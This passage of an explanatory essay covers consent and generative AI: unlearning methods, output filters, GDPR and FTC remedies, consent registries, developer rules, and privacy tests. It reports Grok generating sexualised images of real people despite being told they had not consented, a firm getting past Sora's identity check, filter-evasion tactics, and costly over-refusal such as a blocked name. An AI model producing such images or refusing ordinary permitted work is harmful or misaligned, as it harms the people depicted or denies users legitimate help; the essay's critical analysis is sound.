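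Retraining also does not change existing copies of the old model. If hospitals have downloaded it, they may keep using it unless their contracts require them to switch to the new version. CNIL recommends including this requirement in contracts.

### Training on separate shards

A developer who plans ahead can retrain with less computation. In a method that Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019, the developer divides the dataset into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers, for example by a vote. With 20 equal shards, removing one person's data means retraining one model on 5 per cent of the dataset. The other 19 models never used that person's data, so the guarantee of removal is the same as for full retraining.

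Sharding avoids less retraining as requests accumulate. If each request affects one of the 20 shards at random, the probability that a given shard is unaffected after *n* requests is 0.95ⁿ, so the expected number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
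| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Sharding is mainly useful to developers that have to respond quickly to withdrawal requests. Retraining one shard as each request arrives would take as much computation for 60 requests as three full training runs, compared with 60 full runs without shards. A developer that waits until it has 60 requests saves almost no computation by retraining only the affected shards instead of retraining once from scratch.

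These figures also assume that all of one person's data are in one shard. If the developer scattered the poster's forty messages at random, they would land in about 17 of the 20 shards, and a single withdrawal would mean retraining nearly everything. To avoid this, the developer has to know who wrote each message and keep each person's messages together. It could also put the whole forum in one shard, so that 60 withdrawals by forum members would affect only that shard.

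Using more shards saves more computation. With 1,000 shards, 60 requests would affect about 58 of them, or 6 per cent of the dataset. But each model would learn from only a thousandth of the data, and would probably write much worse than a single model trained on all of it. Bogen and colleagues add that such methods are very expensive for large generative models, and that developers cannot apply them to a model already trained in the ordinary way. Few people who want to withdraw consent today can therefore expect sharding to help.

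The developer can check its records to confirm that it has retrained the right shards. Retraining those shards can miss copies of the withdrawn text, since a reply that quotes the poster may be in a different shard. A sharded system can also infer information that it has not memorised.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes the existing model instead of replacing it. The simplest version runs training in reverse. It adjusts the weights to raise the penalty on the poster's messages instead of lowering it, so that "smoking" becomes a less likely ending for "the surgeon told me to stop". Meanwhile, ordinary training usually continues on other text so that the model keeps its ability to write.

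Briefly training a model to make it less likely to produce a patient's sentence takes far less computation than retraining it from scratch. But many patients' surgeons tell them to stop smoking, so suppressing a sentence about that advice too strongly may worsen the model's answers about smoking and Crohn's disease. If the suppression is too weak, the model may still be able to reproduce the patient's message.

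Some methods come with a mathematical proof that the altered model is probably similar to one retrained without the data. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all of these methods were developed for models that sort things into categories, and the proofs depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice.

Developers usually test unlearning by asking the model about the deleted material and checking that it still performs well on everything else. Comparing it with a model retrained without that material would tell them more, but they use approximate methods to avoid the cost of retraining. The comparison would also be harder to interpret because training is partly random, so even two models trained on the same data can answer differently.

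A model that no longer answers a question may still hold the information. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearned language models after storing them at lower numerical precision, a routine way to cut the cost of running models. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve general performance retained about 21 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before this compression and 83 per cent after it. The unlearning had apparently changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of the change. An operator that tested only the full-precision model could therefore tell the poster in good faith that the messages were gone, even though a hospital that compressed the model might recover them.

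In its draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB accepts that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. It treats unlearning as a possible alternative to filters and retraining if unlearning can one day guarantee deletion. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary on the draft, welcomes the Board's openness about the problem but objects that it does not always adjust its requirements to account for this difficulty.

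### Output filters

A filter checks the model's answers before the user sees them, without changing the model itself. It costs little, can be working within days, and can be updated by the operator whenever somebody withdraws. It hides information without deleting it, much as Google does when it removes links from its search results.

If a person has an unusual name, a filter could block any answer that contains it. The poster's messages contain no name, so the filter would have to look for the town, the employer and the date of the operation together. To honour the poster's request to delete these identifying facts, the operator would have to keep a short record of them.

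CNIL therefore prefers general rules to a list of people who have objected. For example, software can detect and replace personal details in every answer. CNIL also warns that a list may help outsiders work out who is on it. If a model answers questions about everybody except one former forum member, a user could infer that this person objected.

Developers test filters by trying to get around them, for instance by asking in another language or requesting the answer as a story, but they can't be sure they have found every weakness. Filters offer no protection if users can download the model and run it without them. If people can use the model only through the operator's website, a filter is still the most realistic protection the poster can get soon after withdrawing consent.

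### When the model itself contains personal data

If a model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the dataset. *Generative AI and data protection* (Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that storing such a model counts as processing, so a developer needs a legal basis even to keep it on a server.

Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it, and of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant for every person whose data the developer used. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost and the available technology. A model that anyone can download therefore needs more testing than one that only a few employees can use.

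A low average rate of memorisation does not meet this test. A model that memorised one patient in 10,000 would leak very little overall but would not be anonymous, because that patient's data are in it. The developer also has to document its tests, and if the documents do not convince the regulator, the developer may have breached the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance. CNIL thinks that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, since they can supply information about public figures.

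In the Board's view, a model fine-tuned to copy one person's voice can never be anonymous. The radio presenter therefore has a clearer right over a synthetic voice than the poster has over a language model. The Board has since adopted separate guidelines on anonymisation, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's regulator, the IDPC.

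### What follows if the training was unlawful

Training may also have been unlawful from the start, for instance because the developer had no legal basis. A regulator can then fine the developer, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the part of the dataset it should not have used. If that is impossible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and the Opinion tells regulators to consider whether retraining would be enough.

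The effect on later use of the model depends on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data.

| After unlawful training | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The developer uses a model that contains personal data | An order to delete the data also prevents their later use. The unlawful training counts against the developer if it relies on legitimate interests |
| Another company uses such a model | That company must check how the developer trained it, and cannot ignore a finding by a court or regulator |
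| The developer has made the model anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training does not affect it |

One objection to the last row is that a developer could take millions of people's messages without a legal basis and still keep the model, as long as it made sure the model retained none of them. The regulator could still punish the unlawful training, but a large company might treat a fine as the price of the data. The Board's reasoning is sound if the law protects people only from what happens to their information, but less satisfying if the law should also stop companies from profiting by breaking it.

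#### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required a company to delete facial recognition models because of how it made them, whether or not anybody could extract a face from them. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. It alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their pictures, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

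Lawyers call this remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", after the older remedy that makes wrongdoers hand over their profits. The FTC used it again in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose diet app had collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2023 it used the remedy against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

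All three orders were settlements over fairly specialised systems. Deleting a general-purpose language model would affect millions of users, and most of the people in its training data may have no complaint. Ordering the company to retrain by a fixed date and then shut down the old model would be fairer to those users and still deny the company a lasting benefit. Deletion remains appropriate where nearly all of a model's value comes from data its developer had no right to use, as in the Everalbum case.

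### Whether consent that cannot be fully withdrawn is valid

The GDPR requires that people can withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. The forum poster consented with one click but cannot remove the messages from the model that way. The ICO cited a similar difficulty as a reason why developers who scrape the web can hardly rely on consent. The operator arguably never had valid consent either, since it knew that it might be unable to honour a withdrawal.

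The usual reply is that people often give permission they cannot take back. A living donor cannot reclaim a kidney, and someone interviewed for a book cannot recall the printed copies. People still regard these permissions as valid if the person knew beforehand that they were irreversible. CNIL seems to accept part of this argument. It allows an organisation to discard the identifying details it would need to act on a withdrawal, if people agreed after learning, for example, that their data could not be erased from the model.

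The reply is convincing about training but less convincing about running the model afterwards. Surgeons need no further permission once they have transplanted a kidney, but the forum's operator keeps running its model every day. If the model retains nothing recognisable, running it doesn't require the poster's permission, and deleting the messages from the dataset is enough. If the model can repeat the date of the operation, each answer that does so is a new disclosure, and the poster's permission for disclosures ended when they withdrew. Similarly, the book's publisher cannot collect the copies it has sold but can leave the interview out of the next edition.

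The warning therefore helps the operator justify having trained the model, but not letting it reveal the poster's illness indefinitely. It also cannot remove the legal right to withdraw consent. The warning does not help justify using the 2014 messages of members who never received the email, because nobody disclosed anything to them.

"We might not be able to remove their effect" is also too vague for members to understand much about what they are giving up. The operator should say how often it retrains, what it will filter in the meantime and when it will stop using the model. A promise to retire the model by the end of 2028 would give members most of what they want from withdrawal, without relying on any unlearning method. It would also limit the "consent decay" that Pistilli and Trevelin worry about.

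A radio station that clones its presenter's voice cannot justify asking for irrevocable permission on technical grounds. If the presenter withdraws consent, the station can delete the separate model it fine-tuned on the voice, or the short clip it uses to clone it. If the station has paid for the voice until 2027 and the presenter withdraws a year early, it may want some of its money back, and the contract can provide for that.

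## Making a model respect consent when it answers a request

Even after the presenter's recordings are deleted from a dataset, a stranger can upload a short clip of the presenter to a cloning tool and type a new sentence for the cloned voice to say. Usually, only the company that runs the tool can then prevent the imitation. It can refuse, ask for proof of permission, or produce the output with or without a label.

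| Response | A request it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Working out which patient wrote an anonymous forum message | The patient may be the one asking, in order to find old posts and have them removed |
| Ask for proof of permission | New sentences in the presenter's voice | Dishonest users can forge proof, and honest ones may have none |
| Allow with a label | An obvious parody of the presenter for a comedy podcast | Anyone can cut the label off before passing the clip on |
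| Allow freely | A summary of the presenter's career | The model may add false or private details |

How a model should respond depends on what the user asks for. Permission matters most for a synthetic voice or face, which people can mistake for the real person, and much less for written pastiche. Labeling an answer as AI-generated does nothing to reduce the harm of revealing private facts, because that harm comes from who learns them. An employer who reads about a patient's operation in a labeled answer still learns about it.

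### Checking permission for each request

Hutiri and colleagues propose using two AI agents and a database to check permission each time someone asks for an output. People record what they permit in the database, called the consent registry.

The first agent reads the request and sorts its parts into three groups. "Descriptors" are the basic material, such as a song. "Transformations" change that material, for instance by putting it into another singer's voice. "Qualifiers" cover the rest, such as the length of the result, where the user will publish it and for what purpose. The agent also picks out any specific person or work, so it would pick out "Studio Ghibli" but not "anime", which is generic and belongs to nobody.

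The second agent checks whether anyone holds rights relating to the people and works named in the request, looks up the rights holders' conditions in the registry, and compares them with the request. The model generates the output only if the request meets every condition. Otherwise, the user learns what would be allowed. The system logs each output so that the rights holders can be credited and paid. People can change or revoke their consent, set a time limit on it, and see who has asked about them. The system treats anyone not in the registry as having refused.

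Suppose the presenter has registered the permission from the contract, which covers traffic reports on the overnight programme until 31 December 2027.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight's overnight traffic report in the presenter's voice | Allowed | It meets every condition |
| The same report for the breakfast programme | Refused | The permission covers another programme |
| An overnight traffic report in January 2028 | Refused | The permission has expired |
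| A car dealer's advertisement in the presenter's voice | Refused | The permission covers only traffic reports |
| The advertisement in "a warm regional radio voice" | Not checked against the registry | The description names nobody |
| The advertisement in the voice of an uploaded clip | Probably allowed | The system treats uploads as the user's own material |

#### The music example

Hutiri and colleagues illustrate the system with a user who wants to hear "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. They take Grimes's conditions from a real pilot scheme with two music companies. Grimes lets people use the voice with their original material but has not agreed to its use on other people's songs, so the request fails. It would fail anyway because the song is not in the registry. The user learns that Grimes's voice is available for songs they write and record themselves.

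The example shows the system's advantage over an ordinary block on famous names, which would refuse both requests even though Grimes welcomes one. It does not show that the system works, because Hutiri and colleagues only traced one request through a design on paper. They acknowledge that nobody has established how accurately software could do the matching.

#### Identity, coverage and false purposes

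The last row of the table shows the most serious gap. Hutiri and colleagues regard consent as implicit when users supply their own photo or song, which is reasonable if the material is theirs. But most voice cloning starts with an uploaded clip, and a stranger can upload the presenter's clip as easily as the presenter can.

The system could ask the user to read a random sentence aloud and compare that voice with the one in the clip. The company would learn only whether the voice in the clip is the user's. If it is not, the user would have to show permission from somebody else. This check would be much less intrusive than trying to recognise the voice in every clip, which would require a database of everybody's voices, including those of people who wanted nothing to do with AI.

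An impostor could sign up to the registry as the presenter and give permission for anything. Several people, such as a singer, a songwriter and a record label, may also have a legitimate say, and Hutiri and colleagues leave open how to resolve their disagreements.

A registry works well for licensing well-known voices but poorly for protecting private facts. Even if the system treats unregistered people as having refused, it protects only those it recognises. The forum poster has no entry and no known name, so if an employer asks which member of staff had bowel surgery in a certain month, the agent has no name to look up.

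Users can also lie about their purpose. Someone might ask for a birthday greeting in the presenter's voice and then play it in an advertisement. Logs could help trace the clip afterwards, but no check at the time of the request can reveal how the user will use it. Permission to say anything "for private use" is therefore easy to abuse. A narrower permission, such as one that covers only traffic reports, limits the damage because a traffic report is hard to turn into an endorsement.

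Hutiri and colleagues add that it is unclear who should run the registry or how it would work across countries, and that famous artists would probably earn most of the money. Many artists would oppose generative AI even if they could set detailed conditions. People who download the model can run it without the check, just as they can run it without an output filter.

### What developers' own rules require

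OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The top level of rules, which neither users nor developers can override, now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information. Mowshowitz dislikes this change because it came with less emphasis on physical harm. Models also must not get around a restriction by delegating the task, so a model that may not clone a voice should not ask another company's tool to do it.

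The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly states that models should respect contextual integrity, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). In its example, a user who once told the model about her pregnancy asks for a draft message to colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy, although mentioning it in a private answer to her might be fine. Models should also distinguish what a user told them from what they inferred, and must not claim to have deleted or forgotten something unless they know they have.

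Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. That seems true of this one, since hardly anyone would announce a colleague's pregnancy in a status report. The case would be harder if the user asked for a message explaining why the colleague could not lead a project in the spring. The pregnancy may be the true reason, but she may not have told anyone at work. The model could write that she will be unavailable and ask whether she wants to give a reason.

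OpenAI's rules have been more permissive about material that users supply. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025, since replaced), a user uploads a directory of former students and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should comply, because the user already has the directory and many other tools could reformat it. Models should assume that users have the right to share what they upload, because OpenAI's terms forbid users to violate other people's rights.

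This is sensible for a phone list, but the reasoning does not extend to a voice. A user who uploads a clip of the presenter already has that recording, and cloning gives them a new one of something the presenter never said. OpenAI covers likeness in its separate usage policies, which since October 2025 have forbidden using someone's photorealistic image or voice without consent in ways that could confuse others about what is authentic.

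Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists individual privacy among many values that Claude should weigh, alongside access to information, creativity and the protection of vulnerable groups. When a request could cause harm, Claude should consider factors such as how likely and severe the harm is, whether it can be undone, whether the information is freely available, and whether someone consented.

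Askell and colleagues illustrate consent with a user who wants information that could harm only that user. The forum poster's case is different because the person at risk is not the user. If the user claims to have the poster's permission, Claude usually cannot check. Askell and colleagues say such claims can make a request more credible, but warn that people also invent them to get harmful help.

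Giving less weight to harm from freely available information could lead Claude to the wrong answer here, because it might conclude that discussing public forum messages adds little. An employer who wants to identify the poster still needs someone to find the messages and connect the town, the employer and the date of the operation, and Claude would be doing that work.

Anthropic's honesty rules do not settle questions of imitation either. Claude may play a role, because Claude and the user both know that it does not mean what it says. So Claude is not lying when it writes a monologue in the presenter's style. Whether it should help a user pass the monologue off as the presenter's own depends on the harm to the presenter and the audience.

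### Sora and Grok

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, on 30 September 2025. OpenAI set different defaults for different kinds of people and characters, and changed several of them within three weeks.

| Who appears | Rule at launch | Change in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | Only with their recorded permission | Stronger safeguards, after users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without it |
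| Dead public figures | Allowed | OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and let representatives of other recently deceased figures opt out |
| Fictional characters | Allowed unless the owner opted out | OpenAI promised owners control closer to opt-in |

Living people gave permission by recording a short video of themselves, which the app used to verify their identity and copy their likeness. They could then decide who might use it, see the videos that others made, and revoke access. This was a real opt-in to being imitated, separate from any consent to training. However, Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection and so has an interest in finding such flaws, reported getting past the identity check within a day.

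The rule for the dead was the weakest because it relied on someone noticing and complaining. Most families, unlike King's estate, could not get OpenAI's attention. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the app.

Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had no comparable check. From late December 2025, users replied to photographs of women with requests to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had earlier sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The total is approximate, but the practice was clearly very common.

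X first limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers, which made requesters identifiable but did not protect the people in the photographs. In mid-January 2026 it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues, telling it that the people pictured had not consented. Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later that month.

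These tests were small and covered only one product, but they are strong evidence that the new limits did not work reliably. Verifying permission is usually difficult, but Grok did not need to do so here because the reporters had told it there was none. Regulators including Ofcom in Britain, the European Commission and Ireland's DPC opened investigations in January and February.

Living people were supposed to opt in before they could appear in a Sora video, whereas Grok's users needed only a photograph. For sexualised images of real people, even Sora's approach would be too lenient if it relied on users ticking a box to say that everyone had agreed. A general refusal is much safer because the harm is severe and hard to undo, children cannot consent, and few people have a legitimate need for such an image.

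### Testing whether models keep information in its context

According to KIberblick, OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so a published rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves. Researchers have tried to measure that behaviour directly.

In November 2025 Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues published a test called CIMemories. They invented users, each with more than 100 personal details, such as health conditions and financial problems, which they supplied to the model as stored memories. They then asked the model to do tasks such as writing a message to a specific recipient. A detail could be essential to one task and inappropriate in another. For example, a user's diagnosis might belong in a letter to an insurer but not in one to a landlord.

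The worst models revealed up to 69 per cent of the details they should have withheld. GPT-5 revealed only 0.1 per cent on a single task, but its total rose to 9.6 per cent over 40 tasks and to 25.1 per cent when the researchers ran every prompt five times. A low rate per message can therefore still expose a good deal over a year of daily use.

Models that revealed less personal information often did worse on the tasks. A model could get a perfect privacy score by leaving out every personal detail, but a letter it wrote to an insurer would then be useless.

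Shouju Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can leak less private information if, before acting, it lists each flow of information the task would involve, including the sender, recipient and subject, and judges whether that flow is appropriate. On an existing test of AI agents that draft emails and posts after reading private material, this reduced leaks from 33 to 8 per cent of cases for GPT-4o and from 36 to 7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. These models are now old, so the scores are more useful for comparing methods than for judging current products.

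Yan Shvartzshnaider, who wrote the glossary of contextual integrity with Nissenbaum, criticised this kind of research in a 2025 paper with Vasisht Duddu. They argue that many studies use the theory's vocabulary without following its basic principles, which can lead to wrong conclusions and badly designed safeguards. They also warn that a model's answers may change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the options, so a test may partly measure how the researchers posed the question.

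The criticism appeared before CIMemories, but part of it applies to any test with an answer key. Somebody has to decide which information flows are appropriate, and a survey or another model may supply common attitudes rather than the norms of a setting. This matters little when the question is whether to mention a diagnosis in a letter to a landlord, but it would matter a great deal when people who know the setting well could disagree, such as over whether a model may summarise a public patients' forum for a journalist. High scores therefore show that a model avoids obvious mistakes, but are much weaker evidence of its judgement in disputed cases.

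### Hard requests

#### Satire

If a comedian asks for a sketch in which a real news presenter interrupts coverage of a royal wedding to report new roadworks, a model should write it. The presenter has no right to approve jokes about their public work, and nobody could mistake a script for a broadcast.

A realistic recording in the presenter's voice is a harder case, because someone who hears ten seconds of it on social media may think it is real. Asking for the presenter's permission would defeat the purpose of satire. A reasonable compromise is to exaggerate the voice, as a human impressionist would, and start with a spoken announcement. The comedian loses some realism but keeps the joke. The model should be stricter shortly before an election if the target is a candidate and the invented statement is plausible.

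#### Biography

A model should help write a biography of a public figure without the subject's consent, including unflattering facts from reliable sources. If biographers needed consent, politicians could prevent anyone from writing about their failures. The model should be more careful with details unrelated to the person's public role, such as an adult child's illness.

The forum poster did not become a public figure by publishing forty messages. A model can help a writer describe what patients on such forums go through without profiling one of them. If the poster later entered parliament, a model could properly discuss their conduct in office, but probably not their 2014 operation.

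#### Quotation

A model doesn't need permission to imitate the presenter in order to quote what they said on air, provided the words are accurate. The main danger is that the model invents a quotation when it can't find one. It should quote only from a source text available to it and otherwise paraphrase. Having a synthetic voice read a genuine quotation is riskier than printing it, because the clone adds a tone and emphasis that the presenter may never have used. If the original recording exists, there is little reason to use the clone instead.

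Quoting a forum post exactly can harm the person who wrote it, because anyone who pastes the sentence into a search engine may find the thread, the username and the other 39 messages. A model that helps someone write an article about Crohn's disease should suggest paraphrasing the post or asking the poster for permission.

#### A dead relative's voice

A widow has hours of family recordings and asks a model to use them to recreate her late husband's voice reading a letter he wrote to her. He cannot give permission, and perhaps he never thought about it. Refusing would not obviously protect anyone, since the words are his own, he wrote them for her, and nobody else needs to hear them.

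The case changes if she asks for new words, especially words that matter to other people. A synthetic message in which he explains whom he wanted to have the house could deceive his children or a court. Relatives may also disagree about whether they want to hear him at all. In October 2025, Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams. A company could allow private use by close family, refuse to generate statements about property or final wishes, and respect any instructions the person left, though it cannot always tell who counts as close family.

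#### The user's own voice

Someone who wants a copy of their own voice has the clearest right to one. The live check that protects the presenter from strangers will usually confirm in under a minute that the voice belongs to the person asking.

A consent check that requires the speaker to read a random sentence aloud fails for some of the people who need voice cloning most. Motor neurone disease can take away a person's speech, and a synthetic voice made from old recordings can let them sound like themselves again. A company that offers cloning should therefore have another way to confirm consent, such as an identity document and a letter from a speech therapist. This is slower and costs more, but few people need it and it makes a very large difference to them.

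### What refusing too much costs

Askell and colleagues want Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, because refusals have downsides too. With voice cloning, those downsides can be larger than they look. Suppose a cloning service receives 1,000 requests, 950 from people who have permission and 50 from people who do not. If a check stops 90 per cent of the requests made without permission but also 10 per cent of those made with it, it will correctly refuse 45 requests and wrongly refuse 95, so about two-thirds of its refusals will be mistakes.

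Whether the identity check's mistakes are acceptable depends on how much harm each kind does. An honest user who is wrongly rejected loses an afternoon sending another document, while an impostor who gets through might empty somebody's bank account. The figures support a quick way to appeal more than they support dropping the check.

Blocking names is a particularly crude form of refusal. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it had to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Such a block affects everyone who shares the name and prevents them from checking what a model outputs about them, which they need to know before they can correct it.

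Refusals can also favour the powerful. Companies have good reason to protect celebrities who can sue, so they may block a harmless joke about a film star but let a student clone a teenage classmate's voice. A better rule would depend on how much the output could harm the person, famous or not.

### Whether good behaviour can make up for training without consent

A developer might argue that if its model never imitates the presenter without permission and never repeats the poster's messages, it does not matter that neither agreed to training. This argument has some merit because both people worry mostly about what a model will produce. In a notice about its training, Anthropic also mentions privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude may have to weigh. In Europe, safeguards on outputs help a developer pass the balancing test for legitimate interests.

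Passing that test removes the legal need for consent, but it doesn't mean anyone consented. If training on ordinary published text infringes no claim, the developer has no wrong to make up for, and the safeguards it adds afterwards are what it owes everyone. If training did require permission, the safeguards reduce the harm but don't provide that permission. Someone who secretly copies a diary and never shows it to anybody has behaved better than someone who publishes it, but the owner can still object to the copying.

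The developer also has to keep its promise for as long as the model exists. It may change its rules, as OpenAI did with Sora, or sell the model to a company with different ones. A person who refused to let the model train on their data would not have to depend on that promise, at least for what the model might memorise.

Safeguards on outputs also don't stop a synthetic voice that isn't any real person's from taking work away from the presenter. Hutiri and colleagues suggest paying people at several stages: for training, each time a user draws on their work, and when the result earns money. Payments for use would reach artists like Grimes, whom users ask for by name, but not the thousands of speakers whose recordings trained the model. Those speakers could be paid only for training.
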